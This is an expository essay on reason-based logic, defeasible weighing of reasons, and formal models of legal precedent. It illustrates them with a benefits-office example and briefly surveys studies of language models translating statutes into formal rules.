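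Holists usually distinguish two ways in which circumstances can affect a reason. A condition determines whether a fact is a reason at all, and a modifier makes an existing reason stronger or weaker. The most widely endorsed argument for holism concerns special relationships. Suppose a father can save either his daughter or two other children. He is permitted to save his daughter, and perhaps required to. Holists explain this by saying that being her father strengthens his reason to save her, making it at least as strong as his reason to save the other two.

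Reason-based logic can represent context that disables a reason and context that changes its weight. If a promise was made under force, the force excludes the rule about promises, so the promise doesn't count as a reason. Fatherhood can be a reason for the weighing statement that Christy's life outweighs the other two, just as Mary's suitability was a reason to give her longer service more weight than Richard's papers. An atomist can use the same logic if she writes no such exclusions and makes all her weighing statements fit one fixed set of weights.

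In a reason record, an excluded fact has no weight at all. Exclusion in this logic therefore corresponds to a disabling condition, not to what Joseph Raz meant by an exclusionary reason. Suppose a man promises his partner that he will consider only what is best for their daughter when he spends his bonus, and then sees an espresso machine he would enjoy. For Raz, his enjoyment is still a reason to buy the machine, but the promise is a reason not to act on that reason.

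Some critics of weighing argue that the image of scales commits us to atomism, and that we should give up the image because atomism is false. Knoks and van der Torre answer that none of their balancing operations requires a fact to keep the same sign across contexts, which supports the claim that scales are compatible with holism. But the later results about numerical weights show that if weights may change without restriction, almost no principle connects one verdict with another, even though the scales still produce verdicts.

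Holism does not have to be so unrestricted, since a holist can state which circumstances change which weights. Particularists deny this, because they think reasons depend on context in too many ways for any finite set of principles to describe. If they are right, the drafter can record a weighing after each case but cannot write a finite theory that covers every case in advance. Dancy thinks the case for holism leads to particularism, but this is doubtful, because one can accept that a promise made under force is not binding without accepting that the list of such conditions is endless.

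### The café and the burning building

The weight of a reason may also depend on the alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains this with a case from Frances Kamm, using invented numbers. A man has promised to meet a friend at a café. On the way he sees a child in a burning building.

If rescuing the child would only mean breaking his promise, he has to do it. Suppose his reason to save the child has a weight of 100 and his promise a weight of 25. Now suppose he has made no promise, but the rescue would burn him severely. He may then stand by, so his reason to stand by must weigh at least 100. Finally, suppose he has made the promise and the rescue would burn him. He can rescue the child, keep his promise or stand and watch. He may not stand and watch, since he could at least go to the café. But then his promise, with a weight of 25, has outweighed his reason to stand by,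 with a weight of at least 100.

A contrastive reason's weight varies with the alternative. Compared with the rescue, standing by spares the man severe burns, so the reason for it may weigh 500. Compared with going to the café, he avoids the burns either way, so the reason for standing by weighs 0. If an option is permissible only when it loses to no alternative in a pairwise comparison, standing by is impermissible because it loses to the café by 25 to 0.

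These numbers also imply that the rescue is impermissible, because the reason for standing by outweighs the reason for the rescue, 500 to 100. That is clearly wrong, since rescuing the child would be heroic. To avoid this result, some philosophers give each reason two weights. Its justifying weight is its power to make an option permissible, and its requiring weight is its power to make the alternatives impermissible. An option is permissible if no alternative's requiring weight exceeds its justifying weight. The burns might have a justifying weight of 500 but a requiring weight of only 5, while saving the child has 100 of each. The rescue is then permissible compared with standing by, because its justifying weight of 100 exceeds the burns' requiring weight of 5.

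Counting the avoidance of burns in favour of the café too would let the café outweigh standing by 525 to 500 without any weight varying, but this works only if each reason has a single weight. If each reason has separate justifying and requiring weights, and the promise has 25 of each, standing by would have a justifying weight of 500 against the café's requiring weight of only 30, so it would be permissible. With contrastive weights, standing by has a justifying weight of 0 against the café's requiring weight of 25, so it remains impermissible, while the rescue and the café are both permissible. This is a good argument for contrastive reasons, though it depends on accepting the two kinds of weight.

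### From yes or no to better or worse

In the 1994 version, all the reasons for and against a conclusion go into one weighing, whatever the alternatives are. If the conclusion is `Permissible(stand_by)`, the drafter cannot record that the burns matter when standing by is compared with the rescue but not when it is compared with the café. She can solve this by making the comparison the conclusion. A rule can then make the burns a reason for `Preferable(stand_by, rescue)` without making them a reason for `Preferable(stand_by, cafe)`.

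Hage (2005), in *Comparing Alternatives in the Law*, substantially adapted reason-based logic for comparisons of this kind, which he calls qualitative comparative reasoning. He argues that lawyers reason this way when they construct legal theories, compare cases and assess proof. Each of these tasks can require a choice between candidates that all have something in their favour. The benefits office faces the same problem if the woman has two offers. Both jobs may be suitable, and correctly judging each one suitable does not establish which is better.

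The 1994 language can express comparative conclusions but does not connect them. As with the two provisions about the religious procession, a reason to prefer the first job to the second is not automatically a reason against preferring the second to the first. The drafter has to add this link and decide whether preferences may be circular, with the first job better than the second, the second better than a third, and the third better than the first.

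### How weighing statements can fit any set of outcomes

With so few constraints, the 1994 rule can reproduce almost any series of decisions. Take any set of cases that raise the same question, such as whether a job is suitable. Suppose the reasons in each case do not depend on the weighing, and make three assumptions:

- Every case has at least one pro and at least one con.
- Cases with the same pros and the same cons have the same outcome.
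- No fact is a pro in one case and a con in another.

Each case that the office decided yields one weighing statement, with a variable in place of the name of the job. The statement is that the case's pros outweigh its cons if the outcome was "suitable", and that its cons outweigh its pros if the outcome was "unsuitable". Cases that the office left open yield no statement. The theory's only other weighing statements are those that A6 supplies.

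R5 then gives every case its actual outcome. In a case with pros P and cons C, R5 can use only the statement that P outweighs C or the statement that C outweighs P. The statement written for this case gives the actual outcome. The opposite statement could be in the theory only because of another case with the same two sets. If that case had the same pros and cons, then by the second assumption it had the same outcome and so produced the same statement. If its pros were C and its cons were P, facts would have changed sides, contrary to the third assumption. By the same argument, no other case supplies a statement for a case that the office left open. A6 has no effect, because neither set is empty.

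The third assumption is necessary because `Outweighs` has Neutrality built into it. The second is necessary only because the weighing statements contain a variable. If a drafter instead named each job in its own weighing statement, jobs with exactly the same reasons could get different outcomes.

The office could therefore defend a strange series of decisions with three formally correct premises:

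`Outweighs({higher_pay(x)}, {long_journey(x)}, suitable(x))`
`Outweighs({long_journey(x)}, {higher_pay(x), permanent(x)}, suitable(x))`
`Outweighs({higher_pay(x), permanent(x)}, {long_journey(x), night_shifts(x)}, suitable(x))`

A system might classify a well-paid job with a long journey as suitable, the same job with a permanent contract as unsuitable, and the job with both a permanent contract and night shifts as suitable again. Each derivation would be valid, but the weighing statement would only restate the decision in terms of its reasons. Beyond the current case, it would apply only to future cases with exactly the same reasons.

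*The Composition of Reasons* uses the name Wholism for the view that whole combinations of reasons are fundamental and that smaller reasons depend on them. The 1994 rule fits Wholism because each weighing statement is about a complete set of pros and a complete set of cons. If numerical weights may change from case to case, one can likewise choose them each time so that the required side is heavier.

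### Which principles restore content?

Polarity Monotony rules out the office's three premises. If higher pay outweighs the journey, adding a permanent contract cannot make the job unsuitable. If the second job is unsuitable, adding night shifts cannot make it suitable. Polarity Cut rules out the same decisions, because the two principles are equivalent when every case has a definite outcome. The problem also appears in Verheij's 1996 version, where under WEIGHING\* the theory implies that the second and third jobs are each both suitable and unsuitable.

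Counting the possible patterns of outcomes shows how much such a principle excludes. Two possible pros and two possible cons can form nine cases with at least one reason on each side. If the office must decide every case, there are 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns. The 1994 rule allows all of them, while Polarity Monotony allows only 50. The number falls to 36 if each reason must have a fixed weight and the weights on each side add up, with no ties.

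Polarity Monotony allows some things that fixed weights exclude, such as a circle of weighing statements. Suppose higher pay outweighs a long journey, a long journey outweighs a permanent contract, a permanent contract outweighs night shifts, and night shifts outweigh higher pay. Each statement concerns a job with one pro and one con, so Polarity Monotony does not relate them to each other. But no fixed weights can satisfy all four, since higher pay would have to weigh more than itself. The drafter can exclude such circles without numbers by requiring outweighing to be transitive, meaning that if one set outweighs a second and the second outweighs a third, the first outweighs the third.

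Fixed weights also exclude some patterns an office might reasonably want. Suppose higher pay outweighs a long journey, and similar work outweighs night shifts. If weights are fixed and add up, pay and similar work together must outweigh the journey and the night shifts together. But driving home for three hours after a night shift is dangerous in a way that neither drawback is alone. To allow for this, the office would have to treat the combination as a separate con, as in the jogging example. If it could add such combinations whenever it liked, it could again reproduce any pattern. A principle therefore constrains the weighing only if something limits the reasons the drafter may add, or if past decisions bind her.

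One could reply that a logic should not supply this content, just as predicate logic does not determine which premises are true. Hage and Verheij deliberately leave weighing to the domain theory. This is a fair defence of the logic, but not of a record that relies on it. If the office wrote its weighing statement after reaching its decision, a correct derivation is no evidence that the office would have weighed the reasons the same way in another case.

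### One ranking for every context

In *A reason-based theory of rational choice* (2013), Franz Dietrich and Christian List let the properties that matter to a person vary with context but keep her ranking of combinations of properties fixed. Together, these explain her preferences. To compare two options, we note which of the properties that matter in that context each option has, then consult the ranking.

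This accounts for some apparent changes of weight. In Kamm's case, going to the café and standing by share the property of avoiding the burns, but only going to the café keeps the promise. A single ranking can place a rescue without burns first, then going to the café, then standing by, and last a rescue that causes burns. But a ranking alone does not determine which options are permissible, so it does not replace the two kinds of weight.

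The theory has testable consequences. Suppose the woman prefers one job offer to another and then begins to care whether she can work from home. If neither job allows this, her preference must not change. If the same properties matter in two contexts, the ranking of any two combinations of properties must also be the same in both. However, the ranking need not be additive. It can place a hot run and a rainy run each below staying at home but a hot, rainy run above it, so the theory allows the jogger's preferences.

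Reason-based logic likewise separates which facts matter from how they compare, but the 1994 version does not require the weighing statements to form one consistent ranking. Even if it did, the office could explain away an inconsistency by changing the list of facts that matter. Suppose it ranks a day job above a better-paid night job for one applicant and reverses the order for another. It could say that night shifts mattered only in the first case. That is a good explanation if the first applicant has a medical condition and a rule excludes night shifts as a reason against a job for healthy applicants. If the office can point to nothing except the two outcomes, neither is explained by the single ranking.

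## What must the domain theory supply?

Reason-based logic leaves all weighing to the domain theory, so it accepts even an inconsistent series of weighing statements. Hage and Verheij admit that leaving conflicts between rules to the domain theory "heavily burdens" it. The logic has no consistency check, so someone has to write a premise that settles each conflict.

Hage and Verheij accept this burden because they want the logic to contain only principles that hold in every subject area, and many plausible principles fail in law. In predicate logic, "if P, then Q" implies "if not Q, then not P". If the same held for rules, the rule that thieves ought to be punished would yield a rule that a person is not a thief if there is no obligation to punish them. If Peter's difficult youth meant there was no obligation to punish him, that would be a reason to conclude that he is not a thief. They therefore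 leave this principle out of the logic, but show how a drafter could add it as a premise for all rules except rules of law.

Explicit premises are also easier to correct. If a preference for more specific rules gives a bad result under one statute, the drafter can limit that premise to the statutes where it works, whereas she would have to change the logic if the preference were built into it. This is a good argument for keeping such principles out of the logic, but someone still has to find the premises. Hage and Verheij say that empirical research should establish how people reason in each field.

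### A theory of suitable jobs

The benefits example is small enough to write out in full. Hage and Verheij describe it only in words and without any exclusion, so suppose the office also has a rule that disregards a long journey if the woman can work from home. She has two offers, job a and job b, and the facts are as follows:

- Both jobs resemble her old one and pay better: `Similar_work(a)`, `Higher_pay(a)`, `Similar_work(b)`, `Higher_pay(b)`.
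- Both are more than three hours from her home: `Over_three_hours(a)`, `Over_three_hours(b)`.
- She could do job b from home: `Remote(b)`.

The theory has four valid rules:

- A journey of more than three hours is long: `Valid(rule(distance, over_three_hours(x), long_journey(x)))`
- Similar work at higher pay counts for suitability: `Valid(rule(pay, similar_work(x) & higher_pay(x), suitable(x)))`
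- A long journey counts against it: `Valid(rule(travel, long_journey(x), ~suitable(x)))`
- Remote work excludes the travel rule: `Valid(rule(home, remote(x), excluded(rule(travel), long_journey(x), ~suitable(x))))`

Its only weighing statement is that similar work at higher pay outweighs a long journey:

`Outweighs({similar_work(x) & higher_pay(x)}, {long_journey(x)}, suitable(x))`

The remote-work rule uses the later form of `Excluded`, so one remote job does not exclude the travel rule for every job.

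The office can now derive that job a is suitable:

1. Nothing excludes the distance rule or counts against applying it, so the three-hour trip is an unopposed reason, and `Long_journey(a)` follows.
2. By R2, the pay rule and the travel rule are both applicable to job a, because the theory does not imply that either is excluded.
3. By R3, A6 and R5, both rules apply.
4. By R4, `Reason(similar_work(a) & higher_pay(a), suitable(a), pro)` and `Reason(long_journey(a), suitable(a), con)` follow.
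5. The weighing statement matches these reasons exactly, so `Suitable(a)` follows by R5.

For job b, the rule about remote work excludes the travel rule, so the journey is no longer a reason, and `Suitable(b)` follows by A6. The two jobs get the same result, but only the result for job a depends on the weighing statement. If a tribunal rejected that statement, job b would still be suitable, but the office could conclude nothing about job a.

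Suppose two more jobs, c and d, are just as far away but are neither similar to her old job nor better paid. She could do job d from home.

| Job | Similar and better paid | Long journey | Remote | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Yes | Yes | No | Suitable, by the weighing statement |
| b | Yes | Yes | Yes | Suitable, by A6 |
| c | No | Yes | No | Not suitable, by A6 |
| d | No | Yes | Yes | None |

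The exclusion removes the only reason that bears on job d. Since the office has to decide every case, the drafter might add a default rule that makes any offer a reason to call the job suitable. This settles job d but upsets the results for jobs a and c. Job a now has an additional pro that the weighing statement does not list, so under the 1994 rule its suitability no longer follows. Job c now has a pro and a con but no weighing statement that compares them. To avoid this, the drafter has to exclude the default rule whenever the pay rule or the travel rule applies.

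### Who may supply each premise

The table lists what the office needs besides the logic. Who has authority over each item depends on the legal system, but a typical arrangement might look like this:

| Item | Example | Who could have authority |
|---|---|---|
| Classification of facts | The trip takes over three hours, and that is long | An official for the facts, legislation or guidance for the limit, a tribunal on appeal |
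| Validity of rules | The travel rule is in force | The legislature, or a minister acting under its powers |
| Exclusions | Remote work removes the journey | Whoever may make the travel rule, or a court that recognises an exception |
| Conflict rules | A statute prevails over a circular | The constitution, the legislature or the courts |
| Reasons against applying a rule | The travel rule would defeat its own purpose | An official with discretion, subject to the courts |
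| Weighing statements | Pay and similarity outweigh the journey | The legislature if it made the comparison, otherwise an official with discretion or a court |
| Freedom from vicious self-reference | No circular suspends itself | The drafter can look for such rules, but only the rule-maker can change them |

Even classifying a journey as long requires a decision. Hage and Verheij first describe a journey of more than three hours as a reason against a job's suitability, but then state a principle that sets the limit at half an hour. A forty-minute journey would be a reason against the job only under the half-hour limit.

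Hage and Verheij also distinguish two kinds of interpretation. An official may have to decide whether the facts meet a rule's condition, for example whether two days a week at home count as remote work. She may also have to decide which rule a statute expresses, since legislators seldom set out conditions and conclusions separately. They treat the second kind as a question of validity, because a formal rule is valid only if the statute's text justifies it. A programmer who misreads a statute therefore puts an invalid rule into the theory, even though the statute is in force.

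The conflict rules work only if the theory also states which rules conflict. Suppose one rule makes caring for a relative a reason to register the woman as a carer, another makes her search for work a reason to register her as a jobseeker, and a statute says that nobody can be both. The logic only weighs reasons for and against the same conclusion, so it never compares these two. Both registrations would follow, which contradicts the statute and leaves the theory without an extension. *Reason-Based Logic and law* gives a similar abstract example, where excluding either rule solves the problem. Verheij concedes that specifying conflicts is a heavy burden, but he thinks it can also make the notion of conflict more manageable.

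Authority is hardest to establish for weighing statements. If the benefits statute requires only that claimants accept suitable work, the legislature has not compared pay with travel, and someone else has to write that comparison into the theory. If the software contractor writes it, the contractor is deciding benefits policy. A reason record should therefore name who adopted each weighing statement and under what power.

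### How many weighing statements?

Suppose the office recognises five possible pros and five possible cons. Each group has 2⁵ − 1 = 31 non-empty subsets, so there are 31 × 31 = 961 combinations with at least one reason on each side. Without further principles, the drafter has to write a weighing statement for each combination or decide to leave it open. A sixth pro would raise the number to 63 × 31 = 1,953. Some combinations cannot occur, since no job is both permanent and temporary, but each new reason can still roughly double the number the drafter has to consider.

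The two optional rules of 1994 shorten the list by deriving some weighing statements from others. With `r1`, `r2` and `r3` for sets of reasons, `c` for the conclusion and `⊆` for "is included in", they are:

`Valid(rule(strengthening_reasons, outweighs(r1, r2, c) & (r1 ⊆ r3), outweighs(r3, r2, c)))`
`Valid(rule(weakening_reasons, outweighs(r1, r2, c) & (r3 ⊆ r2), outweighs(r1, r3, c)))`

The strengthening rule lets the winning side gain reasons, and the weakening rule lets the losing side lose them. For example, the strengthening rule would have restored the conclusion about job a after the drafter added the default rule.

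How much work the rules save depends on how the office weighs reasons. Suppose it ranks all ten reasons, alternating between pros and cons, and the highest-ranked reason present always decides. One statement that the top pro outweighs all five cons together covers 496 pairs, because the top pro can occur with any of the other pros and against any set of cons. A statement that the top con outweighs the other four pros together covers another 240. By continuing down the ranking, the drafter can cover all 961 pairs with nine statements.

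If the office instead counts reasons and calls a job suitable unless the cons outnumber the pros, the drafter still needs 456 statements. Of these, 251 cover the pairs with equal numbers of pros and cons, and 205 cover the pairs with exactly one more con than pros. The drafter cannot use the two rules to derive any of these results from another, because the rules only yield results where the winning side has a bigger lead than in the starting case. The drafter would do better to write a single premise about the number of reasons on each side.

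The rules also cannot infer that a reason outweighs two others together from the fact that it outweighs each separately. *Reason-Based Logic and law* gives the example of John, a minor and first offender who has robbed and injured Peter. His being a minor first offender may outweigh the robbery alone and the injury alone, but it does not follow that it outweighs both. The weakening rule works only in the other direction, from both offences to each of them. The drafter therefore saves the most work by writing the strongest comparisons she is willing to defend, but mistakes in these also affect the most combinations. If the top pro does not really outweigh all five cons together, that one statement could give the wrong result for hundreds of combinations.

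Both rules can mislead when reasons interact, as heat and rain did for the jogger. A long drive and a start at five in the morning both count against a job, but the roads are empty at that hour. If higher pay outweighs the two together, the weakening rule gives a reason to conclude that it outweighs the drive alone, even though the drive might take twice as long with a start at nine. The strengthening rule can mislead when a job offers very high pay and hires without an interview. Each may make the job attractive, but together they suggest a fraud. The drafter can then make suspected fraud a separate con, which the strengthened statement does not cover.

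The two rules allow exceptions, but the drafter cannot create one just by stating the opposite. Suppose she adds the premise that the drive alone outweighs higher pay. This premise is not a reason against the weakening rule's conclusion, so that conclusion still follows. The theory now contains both comparisons and contradicts itself for any job with these reasons. To create the exception, she has to either exclude the weakening rule for this comparison or add both a rule that gives a reason against the conclusion and a weighing statement under which that reason prevails.

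### Extracting rules from legal texts

Translating legal texts into formal rules by hand is slow. Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, cite anecdotal reports that an experienced coder manages four or five pages a day. They tested language models on 22 passages about complaints, taken from an Australian telecommunications code. Experts had already translated these passages into 52 rules of defeasible deontic logic. This logic represents obligations, permissions and prohibitions, and settles conflicts by ranking one rule above another. A generated rule counted as a full match if its conditions and conclusion meant the same as those of an expert's rule.

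The best results recovered 36 of the experts' 52 rules, or 69%. GPT-4o reached the highest precision, 81%, when it received all the passages at once. It produced 36 rules, of which 29 matched the experts' rules, but it missed the other 23 expert rules. The test was harsh in some respects, since a model lost credit for splitting one expert rule into several equivalent ones, or for adding a rule that the text supported but the experts had left out. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

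A plausible rule can still be useless within the whole theory. The code allows a supplier to close a complaint if it has complied with certain other clauses. The models introduced a term for this compliance but did not use it when formalising those clauses, so nothing in the theory could meet the condition. They also used several names for the same fact, such as the resolution of a complaint within fifteen days. Similarly, in the benefits theory, a weighing statement about `long_journey` would not match a reason called `lengthy_commute`.

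Experts do not agree on the correct translation either. Horner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which three experienced coders independently formalised the same provisions of the Australian Copyright Act. None of their rules matched exactly, and only about 3% had the same meaning. After the coders agreed on a vocabulary, that share rose to between 26% and 53%. Horner and colleagues add that only the courts can give an authentic interpretation, and only of provisions that come before them. The 69% therefore measures agreement with one set of experts, who may have misread the code.

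It is much easier to check that a translation runs than to check that it encodes the same rule as the text. *Closing the Loop* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-4.1 translated French tax law into Catala, a programming language for statutes, and 88.8% of the code was syntactically valid. But *Law And Order* (2026) warns that a program can run and still encode a different rule. In *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model* (2026), researchers converted British clinical guidelines into executable rules, and the most common error was omitting a key component from an otherwise plausible rule. A benefits rule with the same flaw might treat higher pay as a reason that a job is suitable, even when the work is quite different. The rule would run without an error message and count in favour of too many jobs.

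Models can have trouble even finding the parts of a rule. *ANNOTARES* (2026) tested whether models could mark the conditions and legal consequences in German statutes. Most identified consequences better than conditions. The models performed too poorly for practical use on statutes about student aid and building, which tested them outside their main domain of data protection.

Exceptions cause a less obvious error. In *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (2026), AI agents translated the European Union's data protection law into rules. One rule required eight facts, each stating that a particular exception did not hold, for example that nobody's vital interests provided a basis for processing the data. The outcomes were still correct because the facts in the test cases included all eight statements. Ordinary case files seldom list every absent exception, so the rule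 could fail to apply to them. The agents had turned exceptions into conditions, the approach that Hage and Verheij rejected.

Once the exceptions are in the theory, a program can apply them reliably. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) compared language models with a rule engine made by their company, Aethis, on 225 scenarios. One set used an invented statute that requires spacecraft crew to have 500 flight hours and a licence. People aged 60 or over are exempt, except on orbital missions, and anyone with 1,000 flight hours is always exempt. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 61 of the 68 spacecraft scenarios correctly. It was then given ten more attempts at each of the other seven and failed every time. By April, most of these errors had disappeared, although the model's name had not changed.

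The engine answered all 225 scenarios correctly, but it ran the same reference rules that defined the correct answers. Its score therefore shows that it executes rules correctly, and does not measure the error rate of rules written by a model. Simpson and colleagues stress that correct execution does not guarantee correct formalisation.

In *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2025) used OpenAI's o1 model to translate California's food-assistance regulations into constraints for a solver, a program that determines whether a set of statements can all be true. They tested these rules on 50 cases from appeal decisions, each with the agency's explanation, and on a second version of each case with the decision reversed but the explanation unchanged. The solver had to accept the original versions and reject the reversed ones, and its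 reported accuracy was 0.977. It was worse at identifying the provision at fault, with F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, ranging from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship.

This test could miss errors in the rules because o1 translated both the regulations and the explanations. In one case, the agency had stopped a person's benefits because their income exceeded the limit, and o1 produced the same formula from the explanation as from the regulation. If o1 had misread both in the same way, reversing the decision would still have produced a contradiction. Each case also depended on only one provision, so the test did not cover conflicts between rules.

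Legal texts leave out much of what a formal theory needs. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) proposes a method for translating traffic rules into Prolog. A language model first fills in missing knowledge about the scene, such as the fact that a line marking forbids drivers from crossing into the oncoming lane to overtake. These additions can make a rule usable, but the legal text does not state them, so a reason record should mark them as added premises.

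Missing exceptions and priorities are harder to supply, because they determine which rule prevails. *A decision-support system applied to Law* (Bouche-Pillon, Zarate and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that advises law enforcement agencies on whether they may process or share data. The team extracts the rules by hand but plans to automate this step. One article of the relevant EU directive allows agencies to process sensitive data, such as health records, only under certain conditions. The word "only" implies that processing is otherwise forbidden, so the team added a default prohibition and a rule that the permission prevails when its conditions hold. The team relies on legal experts to identify such implicit rules and priorities.

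If the rules still contradict each other, the system shows the conflict to the user, who chooses which rule should prevail. That choice becomes a temporary priority rule until an expert reviews it. This resolves the conflict quickly, but the user may be the officer who wants to share the data and has no authority to set aside a prohibition. Bouche-Pillon and colleagues have so far run only proof-of-concept tests and report no error rates.

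Horner and colleagues did not ask their models to extract priorities because the passages contained too few of them. Even a complete ranking of rules would not give the benefits office weighing statements, which compare whole sets of reasons. If the statute does not compare pay with travel, a language model cannot extract that comparison from it. The model could still write a well-formed weighing statement, but unless the comparison came from the office's past decisions or from someone with authority to make it, the office would be applying a policy that no one had adopted.

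## Can past decisions supply the weights?

If the benefits statute does not compare pay with travel, the office may still have compared them itself, each time it decided a case in which both mattered. Hage proposed early on that a decided case is a reason to weigh the same reasons the same way again. In the notation of 1994, a drafter could write this as a rule:

`Valid(rule(precedent, prevailed(r1, r2, c), outweighs(r1, r2, c)))`

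The rule's condition is that the reasons in `r1` prevailed over those in `r2` in an earlier case on the question `c`. To carry the result over, the drafter has to replace the old job's name with the new one's. The rule yields only a reason for a weighing statement, so the office can depart from a precedent when the reasons against following it are stronger. The office can also exclude the rule for a decision that a tribunal has overturned.

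Hage, Verheij and Lodder argued in 1993 that a decision can play this part because its purpose is to weigh all the reasons for and against something and store the result for later. Like the rule about the rented house, the stored result replaces the reasons that went into it, but not reasons that nobody considered at the time.

A stored weighing is also as narrow as any other weighing statement. A past decision can guide the office beyond exact repeats only if it has consequences for different cases.

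### The reason model

Horty (2011) worked out those consequences in *Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent*. He built on Lamond's (2005) view, in *Do precedents create rules?*, that a precedent is a decision on the balance of reasons in one case, which later courts must treat as correct. Lamond denied that courts make rules when they decide cases, because if they did, it would be hard to explain why later courts may distinguish a precedent, which means declining to follow it because the new case differs in some important way.

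Horty's reason model describes cases by their factors, which are kinds of fact that always count for the same side. The term comes from research on HYPO, a 1980s program that generated arguments about trade secret disputes by comparing them with earlier ones. Its factors included how far outsiders already knew the information and how much the owner had spent on developing it. Horty's two sides are the plaintiff and the defendant, but for the benefits office they can be the pros and cons of calling a job suitable.

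The model has four parts:

- A case consists of the factors present, an outcome and a rule. The rule's condition, `U`, is a set of factors that are present and favour the outcome. It need not contain every factor on the winning side, only those that the court gives as its reason.
- Let `C` be the set of all the factors in the case that favour the losing side. The decision then gives `U`, and every larger set of factors for the same side, priority over `C` and over every subset of `C`.
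- A collection of cases is inconsistent if one case gives a set A priority over a set B and another gives B priority over A.
- Given a consistent collection, a court may decide a new case for a certain outcome and on a certain rule only if adding that decision leaves the collection consistent.

These definitions imply a test for whether two decisions conflict. Suppose one decision went for the pros, citing `U` against the cons `C`, and another went for the cons, citing `V` against the pros `P`. They conflict exactly when `U ⊆ P` and `V ⊆ C`, that is, when the reasons that won each case were all present in the other case and lost.

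The 1993 paper with Lodder contains a good example for this test. Besides Pat, the young shoplifter, it describes Bob and John. Bob, who is seventeen, injured someone in a fight and got away with a warning. John, who is sixteen, stole from a shop and injured a customer who tried to stop him, and the court punished him. The paper gives one weighing result for each case, and youth is always the only reason against punishment. In Horty's model the court may punish John, but it has to cite both the theft and the injury. If it cited only the theft, it would give theft priority over youth, which would contradict the priority set in Pat's case.

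### Two precedents and two new jobs

Suppose the benefits office counts similar work, higher pay and a permanent contract as separate pros, and a long journey, night shifts and a risk to the claimant's health as separate cons. It has decided the first two cases in the table and must now decide the other two.

| Case | Pros | Cons | Outcome | Factors in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Similar work, higher pay | Long journey, night shifts | Suitable | Higher pay |
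| 2 | Similar work, permanent contract | Long journey | Not suitable | Long journey |
| 3 | Higher pay, permanent contract | Long journey | ? | ? |
| 4 | Higher pay | Long journey, health risk | ? | ? |

In case 1, higher pay takes priority over the journey, night shifts and the two together. In case 2, the journey takes priority over similar work, a permanent contract and those two together. The decisions are consistent because higher pay, the deciding reason in case 1, was absent from case 2.

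In case 3, the office could cite only the journey as a reason against the job. Calling the job unsuitable for that reason would give the journey priority over higher pay, which contradicts case 1, so the office has to call it suitable. Its rule has to include higher pay, because citing only the permanent contract would give the contract priority over the journey, contrary to case 2.

The office may decide case 4 either way. It may call the job suitable because of the pay, since neither precedent gives anything priority over higher pay. It may also call the job unsuitable, as long as its rule mentions the health risk, which was not among the cons outweighed in case 1. Either decision adds a priority that later officials must respect.

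Lawyers often describe such developments as changes to rules. On this view, case 1 created the rule that better-paid jobs are suitable, and an official who rejects the job in case 4 narrows that rule by adding "unless the work would harm the claimant's health". Joseph Raz and the legal historian A. W. B. Simpson held that a court may narrow an earlier rule only if the narrower rule still supports the outcome of the case it came from. This exception meets their condition, because nobody's health was at risk in case 1. To reject the job in case 3, the official would have to add "unless the journey is long", and the rule would then no longer support the outcome of case 1. In a later article, *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, Horty presents two seemingly different models of precedent and proves them equivalent. He argues that courts are best understood as building up a shared ordering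 of reasons, one case at a time, rather than as making and amending rules.

Weighing statements lacked content when a drafter could fit one to each outcome, and the reason model restores some of it. Under the model, the second decision in the office's strange series, which rejected a well-paid job after it gained a permanent contract, is inconsistent with the first. But the model compares decisions only two at a time, so it still allows weighing statements to form a circle, as Polarity Monotony does.

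### A fortiori reasoning

Many old decisions record an outcome but no rule. A cautious reader can assume that the outcome depended on all the factors on the winning side. The reason model then becomes what Horty calls the result model, which formalises a fortiori reasoning. For example, if one job was found suitable, another job with at least the same pros and no additional cons must be suitable too.

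*A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* (Van Woerkom, 2025), a dissertation on this principle, illustrates it with bail. If a judge has released a defendant who had strong ties to the community and was unlikely to reoffend but had no history of appearing for trial, she must also release an otherwise identical defendant who does have such a history.

According to van Woerkom, the principle descends directly from reason-based logic. Roth's *Case-based reasoning in the law* (2003) drew on the work of Hage and Verheij and of Prakken and Sartor. His criterion for following a settled case is that the new case supports the conclusion at least as strongly. Roth took his examples from Dutch dismissal law. His theory also allows arguments about whether one statement supports another at all. Horty arrived at the same principle at about the same time.

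A fortiori reasoning can also be derived within reason-based logic. Hage's proposal treats a past decision as a reason for a weighing statement, which says that certain pros outweigh certain cons. The optional strengthening rule of 1994 extends that statement to cases with more pros, and the weakening rule extends it to cases with fewer cons. The resulting a fortiori reasoning is presumptive, whereas in Horty's model it is strict.

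The number of combinations a decision settles depends heavily on which pros its rule cites. In the office with five possible pros and five possible cons, there are 961 combinations with at least one of each. If the office calls a job with three pros and three cons suitable, and its rule cites all three pros, the decision settles 28 of those combinations. If the rule cites only one of the pros, the decision settles 112. An official who cites one pro therefore binds her colleagues in four times as many combinations as one who cites all three. She may not intend this, since her letter may cite higher pay only because it was the easiest fact to state.

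The number of precedents needed also depends on how the office weighs reasons. The nine weighing statements that were enough for an office with a strict ranking of reasons correspond to nine possible precedents, so nine well-chosen cases could settle all 961 combinations. An office that counts reasons would need 456. Neither office chooses its claimants, so even the nine decisive cases may never occur.

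Factors can also make a precedent apply too broadly. If every trip of more than three hours counts as "long", a decision that a job three hours and five minutes away is suitable also binds the office when the next job is six hours away. Horty later extended the result model to dimensions, which are features with ordered values, such as travel time or a risk score from one to ten. A precedent then binds only if the new case is at least as favourable as the earlier one on every dimension. The six-hour job is less favourable on travel time, so the office may reject it.

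### Training data as precedents

A machine-learning system also generalises from past cases to new ones, and van Woerkom credits several researchers, including Prakken and Ratsma (2022), with comparing its training data to a body of precedents. If a system predicts that the office will call a job suitable, one can look for past jobs that were no better than this one and were still called suitable. Any such job supports the prediction by a fortiori reasoning.

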